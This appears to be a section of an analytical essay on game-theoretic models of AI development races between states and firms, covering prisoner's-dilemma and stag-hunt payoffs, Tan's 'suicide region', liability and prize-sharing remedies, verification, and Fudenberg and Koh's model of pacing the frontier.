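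Racing can also help a rival through theft. *Against racing to AGI* reports that AI companies are generally thought to have reached level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where only the highest level can stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. A country that races may therefore develop a system that its rival could not have built but can steal. Its leaders should not assume that the rival would have obtained such a system anyway.

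The same reasoning applies to a pause that only partly works. In the basic model, nobody builds superintelligence if both sides pause, but in practice smaller projects or slower research might still produce it. Suppose either side would have a 50 percent chance of building it by racing alone, which is worth −0.5 when d = 0.2. Suppose also that a mutual pause lowers the chance only to 30 percent, and that each side is then equally likely to control the result. The pause is worth −0.54, so racing is slightly better. If the pause lowers the chance to 20 percent, it is worth −0.36 and is the better choice. These values are based on the assumption that slower development is just as dangerous. If the extra time made superintelligence safer, even a partly effective pause could be worthwhile.

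Companies that hold back can keep selling their existing products. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that keep scaling a technology until each decides to stop. Scaling risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits, as though the technology had crossed an unknown threshold. If both stop, the danger ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

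In this model, a firm whose rival has just stopped at the same level compares how fast further scaling would raise its profits with how likely a disaster is over the same period. If scaling raises profits by 5 percent a year and carries an 8 percent annual risk of disaster, the firm should stop. But if the firm thinks there is only an even chance that the technology can cause a disaster at all, the estimated risk is initially about 4 percent, and it should continue. Doubt halves the estimated risk without reducing the expected profits, because the firm doesn't need superintelligence to make money. Skepticism therefore favors racing here, especially for firms whose ordinary products are growing quickly.

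### Doubt about a decisive advantage

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether AGI would give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the rest of the world. They do not deny that AGI may arrive soon. They imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A system at level 30 might let its owner dominate a rival at level 15, but that doesn't mean it could dominate a rival at level 29. If no single step is decisive, a developer needs a long lead to gain that advantage.

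They give several reasons why a long lead may be hard to get. Military strength may depend mostly on large numbers of weapons such as drones, which take time to manufacture. Returns to extra computing power and data may diminish, so followers can catch up with fewer resources than the leader needs to move ahead. Followers can also steal a model or train their own on its outputs, and a state that feared domination could sabotage or bomb the leading project.

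An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, might still produce a long lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would also make loss of control more likely, and that if control were lost, no human group would hold the advantage. They present none of this as conclusive.

This kind of doubt lowers W and L, because a safe win brings less power and a rival's win does less harm. It doesn't necessarily lower D, because the argument is about one country's lead over another, and AI could become powerful enough to escape everyone's control even if the leading country were only a few months ahead. In the basic model with d = 0.05, suppose W and L fall from 1 to 0.4 and D stays at 9.

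| d = 0.05, W = L = 0.4 | Rival pauses | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause | 0, 0 | −0.83, −0.07 |
| Race | −0.07, −0.83 | −0.45, −0.45 |

The value of racing alone has fallen from 0.5 to −0.07, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The threshold W/(W + D) has fallen from 10 percent to about 4 percent. In RAND's one-shot model, with x = 0.25 and c = 1, the prisoner's dilemma similarly becomes a coordination game once the gap between A and B falls below 4. AGI is certain to arrive in that model, so the change does not depend on its probability.

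Katzke and Futerman argue that the prize and the danger both come from how powerful AI would be in absolute terms, so their argument only seems to conflict with this. Someone who thinks AI will never be able to defeat an army should lower W, L and D together. But someone who expects very powerful AI and doubts that any country could stay far ahead should lower W and L and leave most of D unchanged.

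Doubt about decisive advantage may still lower part of D. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five catastrophic risks, two of which depend on such an advantage. In one, a group uses AGI to dominate the world, and in the other, a state starts a preventive war because it fears domination. The remaining three are takeover by a misaligned system, a gradual loss of human control, and a series of disruptions that ends in collapse. Doubt about decisive advantage favors restraint as long as it lowers D by a smaller proportion than W.

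Their payoff table supports a narrower conclusion than they draw from it. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint is worth 3. Doubt about decisive advantage lowers the value of racing alone to 3, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But against a rival that races, racing is still worth 1 and pausing is worth 0. Racing is therefore weakly dominant, meaning that it is never worse than pausing and is sometimes better. Under these payoffs, a country that was even slightly unsure whether its rival would pause should still race.

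They also leave the payoff from being beaten at 0 in the table, although they write in a footnote that losing would be much less frightening without a decisive advantage. Raising that payoff above 1 would make pausing the better reply to a race, though they don't claim this. They say their numbers show only an order of preference, and they take no position on whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race.

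In the basic model, lowering W and L never makes pausing the better reply to a racer, but it shrinks the advantage of racing, so weaker objections can overturn it. At d = 0.2, a second racer has to raise the chance of superintelligence by 44 percent before pausing becomes better if W and L are 1, but by only 18 percent if they are 0.4. Someone who doubts decisive advantage and also thinks a second racer would speed up the field has a much better case for restraint than either belief provides alone.

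### Doubt about who would win

The variable σ, which Roussel and colleagues describe as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, really measures how much luck matters in deciding who wins. Three other quantities enter their model: how far one state is ahead, how much better winning is than losing, and how severe a catastrophe would be. Severity is measured on a scale where a safe win is worth 1 and, if the loser gets nothing, a safe loss is worth 0. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that pauses and wins has no chance of causing one. Depending on these quantities, the states end up in one of four strategic worlds:

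- **Preemption.** Both states race, and this is the only equilibrium.
- **Trust.** Mutual racing and mutual pausing are both equilibria, as in a stag hunt.
- **Subversion.** The leading state pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the lagging state races because it sees a chance to overtake.
- **Safe Harmony.** Mutual pausing is the only equilibrium.

The paper shows these worlds as regions on graphs, and its formulas give the boundaries in numbers. The table shows how severe a catastrophe has to be for each world when the loser gets nothing. The last two rows describe the same technical lead, which is worth less when luck matters more.

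| Leader's chance of winning at equal pace | σ | Preemption | Trust or Subversion | Safe Harmony |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (no leader) | 0.1 | below 1.6 | Trust, 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 50% (no leader) | 0.2 | below 0.8 | Trust, 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
| 90% | 0.1 | below 1.0 | Subversion, 1.0 to 3.7 | above 3.7 |
| 75% | 0.2 | below 0.6 | Subversion, 0.6 to 1.6 | above 1.6 |

More luck lowers every boundary. The basic model's values, W = L = 1 and D = 9, give a severity of 4 on this scale, because catastrophe is 8 worse than a rival's safe win and one's own safe win is 2 better. At that severity, two evenly matched states need to trust each other when σ is 0.1, but when σ is 0.2, each prefers to pause whatever the other does.

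In this model, pausing can be the best reply to a racing rival because a state that pauses may still win. If the states are evenly matched, the pausing state wins 18 percent of the time when σ is 0.1 and 32 percent when σ is 0.2, and its superintelligence is then perfectly safe. One state builds superintelligence even if both pause, so the model's pause is closer to a slow, careful race than to a ban. This kind of pause fits the Future of Life Institute's proposal to wait until development is safe, assuming that waiting would remove all of the risk. The model does not show that states would gain from giving up superintelligence.

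*The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary of the paper for general readers by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, refers to uncertainty about "the path to superintelligence", which is a better description of σ. It says that a moratorium can be in a state's interest under some conditions, but it doesn't claim that those conditions hold now. It adds that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect racing to be worth the risk.

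Other models support the result if σ is read as luck. In RAND's one-shot game, x moves toward one half as accelerating becomes a less reliable way to win. With A = 10, B = 2 and c = 1, raising x from 0.25 to 0.4 reduces the gain from accelerating alone from 2 to 0.8. The gain is then below the cost, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game.

Emery and colleagues use a variable called decisiveness, which works in the opposite direction and measures how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of victory. In less decisive races, lagging developers, who cut more corners, win more often, which adds danger. But cutting corners also does less to improve anyone's chances, so developers have less reason to do it. Emery and colleagues find that more decisive races are at least as dangerous as less decisive ones under most of the parameter values they try.

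A government that doubts superintelligence is possible can't use these results to justify a pause. It would need evidence that racing harder is an unreliable way to win, for example that developers with much less computing power often catch up. Such evidence would weaken the case for racing even if superintelligence were certain to arrive.

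## What a rival does to the calculation

A government with no rival can compare building superintelligence with leaving things as they are. In the basic model at d = 0.2, building is worth −1 and holding back is worth 0, so it should hold back. A government with a rival can't make that comparison, because holding back no longer guarantees that nobody builds. If the rival is certain to race, racing is worth −1.8 and holding back is worth −2.6. Racing is now the better choice because the rival lowers its value by only 0.8, compared with 2.6 for holding back.

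Most governments are between these cases, since they don't know what the rival will do. Let b be the probability that one side assigns to its rival racing.

### How likely the rival has to be to race

When W and L are equal, racing gains a side the same amount whatever its rival does. Against a rival that pauses, it brings a chance of a win worth W. Against a rival that races, it turns a loss into a win half the time. The expected gain is (1 − d)W in both cases. The added danger does depend on the rival. If the rival pauses, racing creates an expected loss of dD that would not otherwise exist. If the rival races, that loss exists anyway. Racing is therefore the better choice if (1 − d)W is more than (1 − b)dD, which rearranges to

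b > 1 − (1 − d)W/(dD).

This calculation does not come from a published paper, but it follows directly from the four payoffs. With W = L = 1 and D = 9, it gives these thresholds:

| Chance of catastrophe, d | Race if b is above |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | any value, including 0 |
| 10% | 0 |
| 15% | 0.37 |
| 20% | 0.56 |
| 30% | 0.74 |
| 50% | 0.89 |

The probability of superintelligence, q, isn't in the formula, for the same reason it isn't in the threshold between the two games. The rival's values do matter. If the rival's safe win would be a loss of only 0.2 instead of 1, there is less to gain by beating it, and at d = 0.2 the threshold rises from 0.56 to 0.68.

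The rival has its own estimate, b, of how likely the other side is to race, which makes both sides' estimates unstable. Suppose that at d = 0.2 each side thinks the other is 50 percent likely to race, so both pause. If a belligerent speech then raises one side's estimate to 60 percent, that side should race, and a rival that expects this should race too, even though the technology hasn't changed.

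### Tan's suicide region

In *The Suicide Region* (2025), David Tan, a finance researcher at Macquarie University, reaches the bleaker conclusion that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on whether rivals race. He begins by asking why the United States and China are speeding up when the standard theory of investment under uncertainty implies that firms should delay an irreversible investment that might go badly wrong.

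In his model, the first player to deploy AGI is the leader and the other is the follower. The leader pays a cost I. With probability 1 − d the AGI is safe and worth V, and the follower gets a share f of that value. With probability d there is a catastrophe that costs each player D. (Tan writes S for the follower's share and π for 1 − d.) The payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − d)(1 − f)V − dD − I
- Follower: (1 − d)fV − dD

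Both payoffs contain −dD, so it drops out of the difference between them, which Tan calls the cancellation effect. He expects f to be close to zero, because the first AGI would let its owner dominate every field. Leading is then better than following if V is above I/(1 − d), the preemption threshold. But deploying has a positive expected value only if V is above (I + dD)/(1 − d), the survival threshold. The range between the two thresholds is the "suicide region", where a player deploys to avoid coming second even though deploying has a negative expected value.

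If d = 0.2, D = 9 and I = 0.2, the preemption threshold is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and the survival threshold is (0.2 + 1.8)/0.8 = 2.5. When V is 1, the leader's expected payoff is 0.8 − 1.8 − 0.2 = −1.2 and the follower's is −1.8, so each would rather lead. Doubling D to 18 lowers these payoffs to −3 and −3.6. Leading is still better by 0.6, but the survival threshold rises to 4.75. In this model, a worse catastrophe therefore doesn't deter anyone and only widens the range of V at which the players deploy at an expected loss. For the same reason, Tan doubts that a limited disaster would slow the race.

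Tan assumes that every year of safety research cuts d by the same proportion. If ten years of research had brought d down to 20 percent, a lone developer with these payoffs would need to wait about 5.7 more years for d to reach 8 percent, where deployment breaks even. A developer that expects its rival to deploy first doesn't have time to wait that long.

Tan stresses that the follower loses its sovereignty, which is a reason to race, but his payoffs leave out this loss. When f is zero, the follower's payoff from the leader's safe success is 0, the same as if nobody had built AGI. Including the loss would lower the preemption threshold further.

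### What Tan assumes about the rival

In the basic model, a catastrophe that is large or likely enough turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where each developer does best to pause if the other pauses. Tan finds that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference. Both results are arithmetically correct, but they rest on different assumptions about the rival.

The follower's payoff includes dD because the leader has already deployed. So when Tan compares leading with following, he assumes that a player who waits will see its rival deploy, which is to say that b = 1. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability b. With f at zero, waiting is worth −b × dD, and deploying is better if

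(1 − d)V − I > (1 − b)dD.

Tan's two thresholds are special cases of this condition. If a player is certain that its rival will deploy (b = 1), the right-hand side is zero, D disappears, and the condition is his preemption threshold. At b = 0, where the player is certain that its rival won't deploy, it is his survival threshold. With V = 1 and the other numbers as before, deploying is better only if b is above two thirds. If deployment cost nothing, the threshold for b would be 0.56, as in the basic model.

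Tan states this assumption openly in his May 2026 revision of the paper, titled *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. He writes that RAND's models, in which cooperation can be stable, describe the choice before a race begins. In his own model, the race is already underway, and the rival's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred".

His evidence for that default is that American and Chinese investment rose while experts were warning about the danger. But investment would also rise in a stag hunt in which both sides had lost trust. To know b, a government needs to know how its rival would respond to seeing it stop, and current spending is weak evidence of that. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, gives some reason to put b below 1. In that model, if the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the trailing one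 is not very capable, the trailing one uses the risky technology only if it catches up.

Under Tan's own payoffs, players can also rationally hold back inside the suicide region. If V is 1 and neither player deploys, both stay at 0, while a player that deploys alone has an expected payoff of −1.2. Each player therefore does best to wait if the other waits, so the mutual rush that Tan describes is one of two equilibria.

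Tan contrasts AGI with a nuclear standoff, in which the threshold for a first strike does rise with the destructiveness of war. He attributes the difference to retaliation, since a country that has lost the AGI race can't strike back. But in the nuclear case he sets the payoff from waiting at about zero, which assumes that a country that doesn't strike won't be struck. His formula is then the same as his survival threshold for AGI when f is zero. Retaliation is a good reason to expect a nuclear rival to hold back, but a rival that would lose by deploying an unsafe AGI also has a reason to hold back, even if nobody could punish it afterwards.

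### The saviour premium

The cancellation also requires that AGI be equally dangerous whoever deploys it. Many developers believe they are more careful than their competitors. If a developer puts its own chance of causing a catastrophe at 20 percent and its rival's at 30 percent, letting the rival go first adds 10 percentage points of risk. Tan calls the value of avoiding this added risk the "saviour premium", which equals D multiplied by the difference between the two risks.

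With D at 9, the premium is 0.9, which raises the advantage of leading from 0.6 to 1.5. With D at 18, the premium is 1.8 and the advantage is 2.4. At either value, the developer would rather deploy than follow, even if a safe AGI were worth nothing to it. Because the advantage grows with D, the people most worried about catastrophe can have the strongest reason to race.

This result also depends on b, the probability that the rival deploys if the developer holds back. Holding back carries a risk of b times the rival's d, while racing carries the developer's own d. A larger D strengthens the case for racing only if holding back carries the greater risk. If d is 20 percent for the developer and 30 percent for the rival, b has to be above two thirds. At b = 0.5, holding back carries a 15 percent risk and racing carries 20 percent, so a larger D strengthens the case for holding back, even for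 a developer that really is safer than its rival.

Tan says that the premium formalizes the "unilateralist's curse". *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes this problem for people who all want what is best for everyone. If each of them can act alone and follows their own judgment, someone will act more often than is optimal. Suppose that releasing a system would be a mistake, and that each of five developers has an independent 10 percent chance of thinking otherwise. The chance that at least one of them releases it is 41 percent. Armstrong's reply, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), starts from the similar "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

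The curse only partly resembles Tan's model. It comes from errors of judgment among people with the same goal, while Tan's players want to win and would race even if they made no errors. The saviour premium does create a similar selection effect, because the developer that most overestimates its own safety has the most reason to hurry. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* disputes that acting alone is usually harmful, pointing out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record doesn't support their principle of conformity.

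When two rivals each believe they are the safer developer, at least one is wrong, though the other may be right. Tan cites Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman as leaders who have justified racing by claiming to be safer than their rivals, and at most one of their companies can be the safest. Altman's argument, as Tan reports it, is that American AGI is the only hedge against authoritarian AGI, which is a reason to set L high but isn't evidence about d. An independent audit of both developers would be better evidence of which is safer than either one's confidence in itself.

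The developer would also have to remain safer than its rival despite deploying early. Under Tan's assumption about safety research, a developer that would reach a 20 percent risk after ten years would still have a 30 percent risk after seven and a half. If it has to deploy two and a half years early to beat a rival with a 30 percent risk, it is no safer than that rival.

### Liability and prize-sharing

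Tan proposes two ways to close the suicide region, making unsafe deployment more expensive and making second place less bad. Under the first, the leader would owe a private penalty if its AGI turned out to be misaligned. The follower would owe nothing, so the penalty doesn't cancel out when comparing their payoffs. When f is zero, the preemption threshold becomes (I + d × penalty)/(1 − d).

The first draft gets the size of the penalty wrong. Tan wants the preemption threshold to be at least as high as the survival threshold, and he gives the minimum penalty as f(I + dD)/(1 − f), which is zero when the follower gets nothing (f = 0). But in that case his formulas for the preemption threshold, (I + d × penalty)/(1 − d), and the survival threshold, (I + dD)/(1 − d), are equal only if the penalty equals D. In the example the penalty has to be 9, and with no penalty the thresholds would stay at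 0.25 and 2.5. The printed minimum also moves in the wrong direction as f increases. If the follower gets a quarter of the prize, the required penalty falls to about 5.7, while the printed minimum rises from 0 to about 0.7.

The May 2026 version replaces this bound with a penalty of 2D, or 18 in the example. Tan now aims at the higher threshold at which deployment begins to benefit the two players combined. Each player loses D in a catastrophe, so that threshold is (I + 2dD)/(1 − d), or 4.75. A penalty of D is enough to close the suicide region as he defines it, and the extra D makes the leader also take account of its rival's losses.

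Tan acknowledges that nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of global ruin. He thinks liability would work best for disasters that people survive, and that even a partial penalty would help. Because no regulator could collect a penalty after extinction, he wants developers to post the money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. His equation doesn't match this design, because it multiplies the penalty by d, as if the developer paid only after a misalignment. If the developer paid whether or not a misalignment occurred, the required sum would be 2dD, which is 3.6 instead of 18. That is still enormous when D includes extinction, but it makes the proposal less hopeless than his figure suggests.

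Enforcement is a harder problem, because Tan's players are sovereign states and no regulator can make the United States and China post bonds. Liability fits companies better, since a government can impose it on all the companies in its territory, but it does nothing about a rival abroad.

The other remedy is to share the prize, for example through a "windfall clause" that commits the winner to redistribute its profits. Tan's formula for the required share, dD/(I + 2dD), gives 47 percent in the example. At that share, the preemption threshold rises to 4.75 and the region disappears. With V fixed at 1, a share of 37.5 percent is enough to make following as good as leading.

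The assumption that makes this remedy necessary also undermines it. Tan expects the follower to get almost nothing because the leader would dominate it completely, but a leader that dominant could refuse to share. Military supremacy is also hard to split in half. Sharing before anyone has won avoids some of these problems. In *The IAEA Solution*, a model of competition between a technological leader and a laggard, the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can be self-enforcing. When the rewards of being ahead are high, whether the pact can prevent a race depends on the size of the gap between the two.

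### How competition raises the danger

The basic model keeps d fixed, and Tan gives the leader and follower the same d. A rival can also raise d, because developers who fear losing may take fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI is safe with a probability equal to its safety level. A team with no rivals would take every precaution, since skipping any would gain it nothing.

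How much a team cuts depends on what they call enmity. Each team values its own safe AI at 1 and a disaster at 0, and values a rival's safe AI at 1 minus the enmity. At an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. The basic model's values, W = L = 1 and D = 9, correspond to an enmity of 0.2, because losing instead of winning costs 2 and a catastrophe instead of winning costs 10. Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability, even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. For μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

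| Teams | Enmity | Know nothing | Know their own | Know everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0% | 44% | 19% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0% | 54% | 39% |

Reducing enmity never makes the race more dangerous, and ignorance is always the safest condition. The percentages mean little because μ is arbitrary. A larger μ makes skill matter more than corner-cutting, which reduces the danger.

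If competition raises d, the case for racing against a rival that is certain to race is weaker than the basic model suggests. Suppose a rival racing alone has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, so that pausing is worth −2.6. If a second racer puts both under enough pressure to raise that chance above 29 percent, mutual racing is worth less than −2.6, and pausing is better at every value of b.

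Polborn shows that developers may take large risks even when catastrophe is much worse than losing. In his model, looser restrictions make a player's technology stronger but raise the risk of a catastrophe that strikes everyone, and that risk depends on the loosest restrictions any player chooses. He considers a case with two players, a prize worth a tenth of the loss from catastrophe, and a risk that rises steadily as restrictions loosen. The safest equilibrium has a 7 percent chance of catastrophe if strength matters moderately in the contest, and a 42 percent chance if it matters ten times as much.

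The prize is small in both cases, but a player can gain a large part of it by being slightly more reckless. In the 42 percent case, a player that makes its restrictions 1 percent looser than its rival's raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 57 percent, while adding less than half a percentage point to the risk of catastrophe. Both players have an incentive to keep loosening their restrictions until the risk is high enough to cancel it. Neither can then make the world safer by tightening only its own restrictions, because the other's looser restrictions would still determine the risk.

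The result holds only if at least one player wants to win. When Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, first heard that an atomic bomb might ignite the oceans, he thought it better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to run any chance of ending humanity. Polborn treats this as placing no value on winning. If every player felt this way, the safest equilibrium would carry no danger. Compton later agreed to go ahead if the risk was below about three in a million, though Polborn calls the precision of that figure "pure fantasy".

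Polborn finds that danger is greatest with two rivals, as long as players value winning no more than they fear catastrophe, while Armstrong and colleagues find that adding teams usually increases the danger. In Polborn's model, a reckless player adds to the risk whether or not it wins, and it is less likely to gain from recklessness when it has many rivals. Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's precautions. A team with many competitors will probably lose, so its carelessness will probably do no harm, and it has less reason to be careful.

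### What rivals know about each other

Albert Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb, he "would have done nothing for the bomb." Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) use the remark in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, the journal version of the paper on information hazards, to show how much can depend on a mistaken estimate of a rival.

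One extension of the model by Armstrong and colleagues lets luck affect who wins. When states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drop their precautions. The second effect is larger only when a small lead is very likely to decide the race. In one example with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge until a performance lead equal to a tenth of the full range of safety choices gives about a 65 percent chance of winning, and more dangerous beyond that point. States that don't know even their own capability are always at least as safe as states that know only their own.

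Their historical cases fit this pattern. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the United States would give up a race it thought it had lost. The US Air Force estimated that the Soviets could have hundreds of missiles by 1959, and the United States instead built its own as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Unlike Khrushchev's boast, the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 publicly demonstrated a real but small lead, and it too led the United States to speed up.

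These cases illustrate the model more than they test it. The danger of the missile race was a larger arsenal, whereas the model is about accidents while developing something new. Khrushchev's boast is still a useful warning about b, because a state that exaggerates its progress to discourage a rival may convince the rival that it must hurry.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. A state's own caution then protects it less, because the other state may be careless. When enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own capability, each invests up to 45 percent less in safety if both states' precautions count equally than if only the winner's count.

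### What verification does to b

A government that can check on its rival can base b on evidence instead of guessing. Suppose d is 0.2, so the threshold is 0.56, and the government thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to be racing. Without inspections, it should race. Suppose inspectors would catch a secret race 80 percent of the time and raise a false alarm 10 percent of the time. A clean report would lower b to 25 percent, so the government should pause, while an alarm would raise b to 92 percent, so it should race.

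The inspections can be much worse than this and still be useful. If b starts at 60 percent, a clean report justifies a pause if inspectors would catch more than a quarter of secret races. If b starts at 90 percent, they would have to catch more than 87.5 percent. Governments that trust each other less therefore need better inspections, but they are probably also less willing to let inspectors in.

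Tan expects verification to work well early in a race and badly near the end. If monitoring of computing hardware and independent audits show that a rival is years from being able to deploy, b is close to zero for now. A leader can then ignore the preemption threshold and wait until deployment is worthwhile in itself. But if inspectors report that the leader is nearly ready, the laggard's b rises toward 1. Tan fears the laggard would then rush out an unsafe system in self-defense, so he wants to combine verification with prize-sharing.

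This last-minute rush is less likely than he suggests, according to his own formula for rivals with different levels of safety. If the leader's system has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, following is worth −1.8 in the example. Deploying first is better for the laggard only if its own system's risk is below 26 percent. If the leader's safe win would also leave the laggard worse off by 1, the limit rises to 34 percent. A laggard that knows its system is far more dangerous than the leader's should therefore let the leader go first, even at b = 1. The rush is a serious danger when the two are almost equally safe, or when the laggard wrongly thinks they are.

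Inspectors may therefore do more good by reporting some facts than others. Evidence that a rival has stopped large training runs lowers b, whereas evidence that its best system is just behind one's own can start the kind of race that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe, at least where a small lead is likely to be decisive.

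## Races that unfold over time, in models and experiments

In most of the models so far, each side chooses once, to race or to pause, but real developers choose repeatedly. They can often see how far a rival has got, they sell products while they work, and a developer that slows down this year can speed up next year. Restraint is less risky if a developer can detect a rival's betrayal and respond to it. But the income from each new system is a reason to keep going, whether or not superintelligence ever arrives. RAND's repeated model includes interim returns of this kind, but its countries choose between only two speeds.

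### Pacing the frontier

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

In the model, each firm has a level of capability and chooses at every moment how fast to raise it, from zero to a maximum speed of one. The safety threshold represents the state of safety research and institutional preparedness. It rises at a fixed speed g, which is below the firms' maximum and which neither firm can change. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can strike at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, λ, is the yearly rate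 at which disasters strike, and it may grow as the leading firm gets further above the threshold.

A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate, β. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow at α − β a year. If both pace, meaning their capabilities rise along the threshold at speed g, profits grow at only g(α − β), but there is no danger.

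With a constant hazard, it's easy to work out which is better for the firms. Suppose they start level on the threshold and discount future profits at rate r. Profits that start at 1 a year and grow at rate x are worth 1/(r − x) in total. A constant hazard works like extra discounting, because each year's profits arrive only if there has been no disaster by then. So the two outcomes are worth:

- Both pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β))
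- Both racing: 1/(r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if the hazard λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β), which is the profit growth that the firms give up by pacing. If g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.1, profits grow at 10 percent a year in a race and 5 percent under pacing, so pacing is worth at least as much if the hazard is 5 percent a year or more. With a discount rate of 15 percent, pacing is worth 10 years of current profits. Racing is worth 12.5 years at a 3 percent hazard and 7.7 years at an 8 percent hazard.

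As in Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, doubt that the technology could cause a disaster favors racing, because it lowers λ but not the growth rates.

### When pacing is an equilibrium

The 5 percent condition compares two joint outcomes, which no firm can choose alone. To predict what firms would do, Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria in strategies that depend only on the current levels of capability and safety. The table applies their result to a constant hazard, with illustrative values of α = 0.3, β = 0.2 and g = 0.5.

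| Hazard | In the example | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 5% a year | Racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing is not |
| Between the two cutoffs | 5% to 15% | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 15% | Pacing is an equilibrium, and always racing is not |

Pacing fails below the lower cutoff because a firm that races forever gets at least the joint-racing payoff, whatever its rival does. If that payoff is higher than the payoff from pacing, either firm will race instead.

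The upper cutoff comes from the case of a firm slightly ahead of a rival that never slows down. By slowing to the speed of safety, the leader avoids all danger until the rival catches up. But it gives up 15 percentage points of growth, compared with 5 if both firms slowed, because its rival keeps gaining. Slowing alone is therefore worthwhile only above 15 percent. Between 5 and 15 percent, slowing is worthwhile only if both firms do it, so they are in something like a stag hunt.

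A leader can lose little by slowing alone. In one of the paper's numerical examples from this middle region, a leader facing a relentless rival earns only 1.5 percent less by slowing until the rival catches up than by racing throughout.

Pacing also depends on where the firms start. Systems already above the threshold stay dangerous during a pause, so firms far above it would have to endure years of hazard without growth. At an 8 percent hazard and a 15 percent discount rate, two evenly matched firms both do better by pausing than by racing only if safety will catch up within about 2.3 years. At a 20 percent hazard, the limit rises to 5.2 years. An agreement to slow down may therefore become harder to reach the longer the firms have been racing.

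Firms can also use threats that depend on past behavior. Both might pace until one speeds up and then race forever, much as in RAND's truce. This threat is enough to sustain pacing in the middle region. However, cooperation isn't always safe. If the discount rate and the hazard add up to less than α, as they do in the example at 8 percent, some equilibria give both firms higher payoffs than pacing does. In these equilibria, the firms take turns developing above the safety threshold, and each tolerates the other's dangerous turn in return for its own.

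The cutoffs reflect only the firms' interests, because a disaster hurts the firms only by ending their profits. In the example, the firms race when the hazard is 4 percent a year, even though the chance of disaster within ten years is 33 percent. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would be easier to restrain if they also counted the losses to society. The 5 percent cutoff therefore doesn't show how much danger the public should accept.

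Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because pacing then sacrifices less growth. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs in the example from 5 and 15 percent to 2 and 6 percent. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances at almost the maximum speed.

Patience doesn't affect the cutoffs when the hazard is constant, which is why r dropped out of the comparison. If the hazard rises during a race, patient firms give more weight to the later, more dangerous years and are more willing to pace.

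### Hidden progress

Firms don't see everything their rivals build, since rivals may use their most capable systems internally for some time before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. Rivals see the capability only when it is deployed, which is also when it starts to produce profits and danger.

A firm can now break a truce and build a lead before its rival finds out. The rival can then race too, but it can't close the gap because both firms are moving at the maximum speed. Pacing fails at any detection lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and it is an equilibrium at any lag if the hazard is above the upper cutoff. Between the cutoffs, it is an equilibrium only if the lag is short enough. With the example's values, the longest lag that allows pacing is about one year at a 6 percent hazard and about three years at 8 percent.

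Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. They suggest having an embedded evaluator, such as the research organization METR, track a firm's research. Revealing progress makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it, because joint racing is also an equilibrium at every lag.

Emery-Xu and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, warning that such knowledge can make a race more dangerous, but they model a race that ends when someone wins. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms compete for a continuing stream of profits, and a small lead never decides the contest. Whether transparency helps probably depends on which model is closer to reality, and people who expect superintelligence to give a decisive advantage have more reason to worry about transparency.

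### Sabotage and accumulating risks

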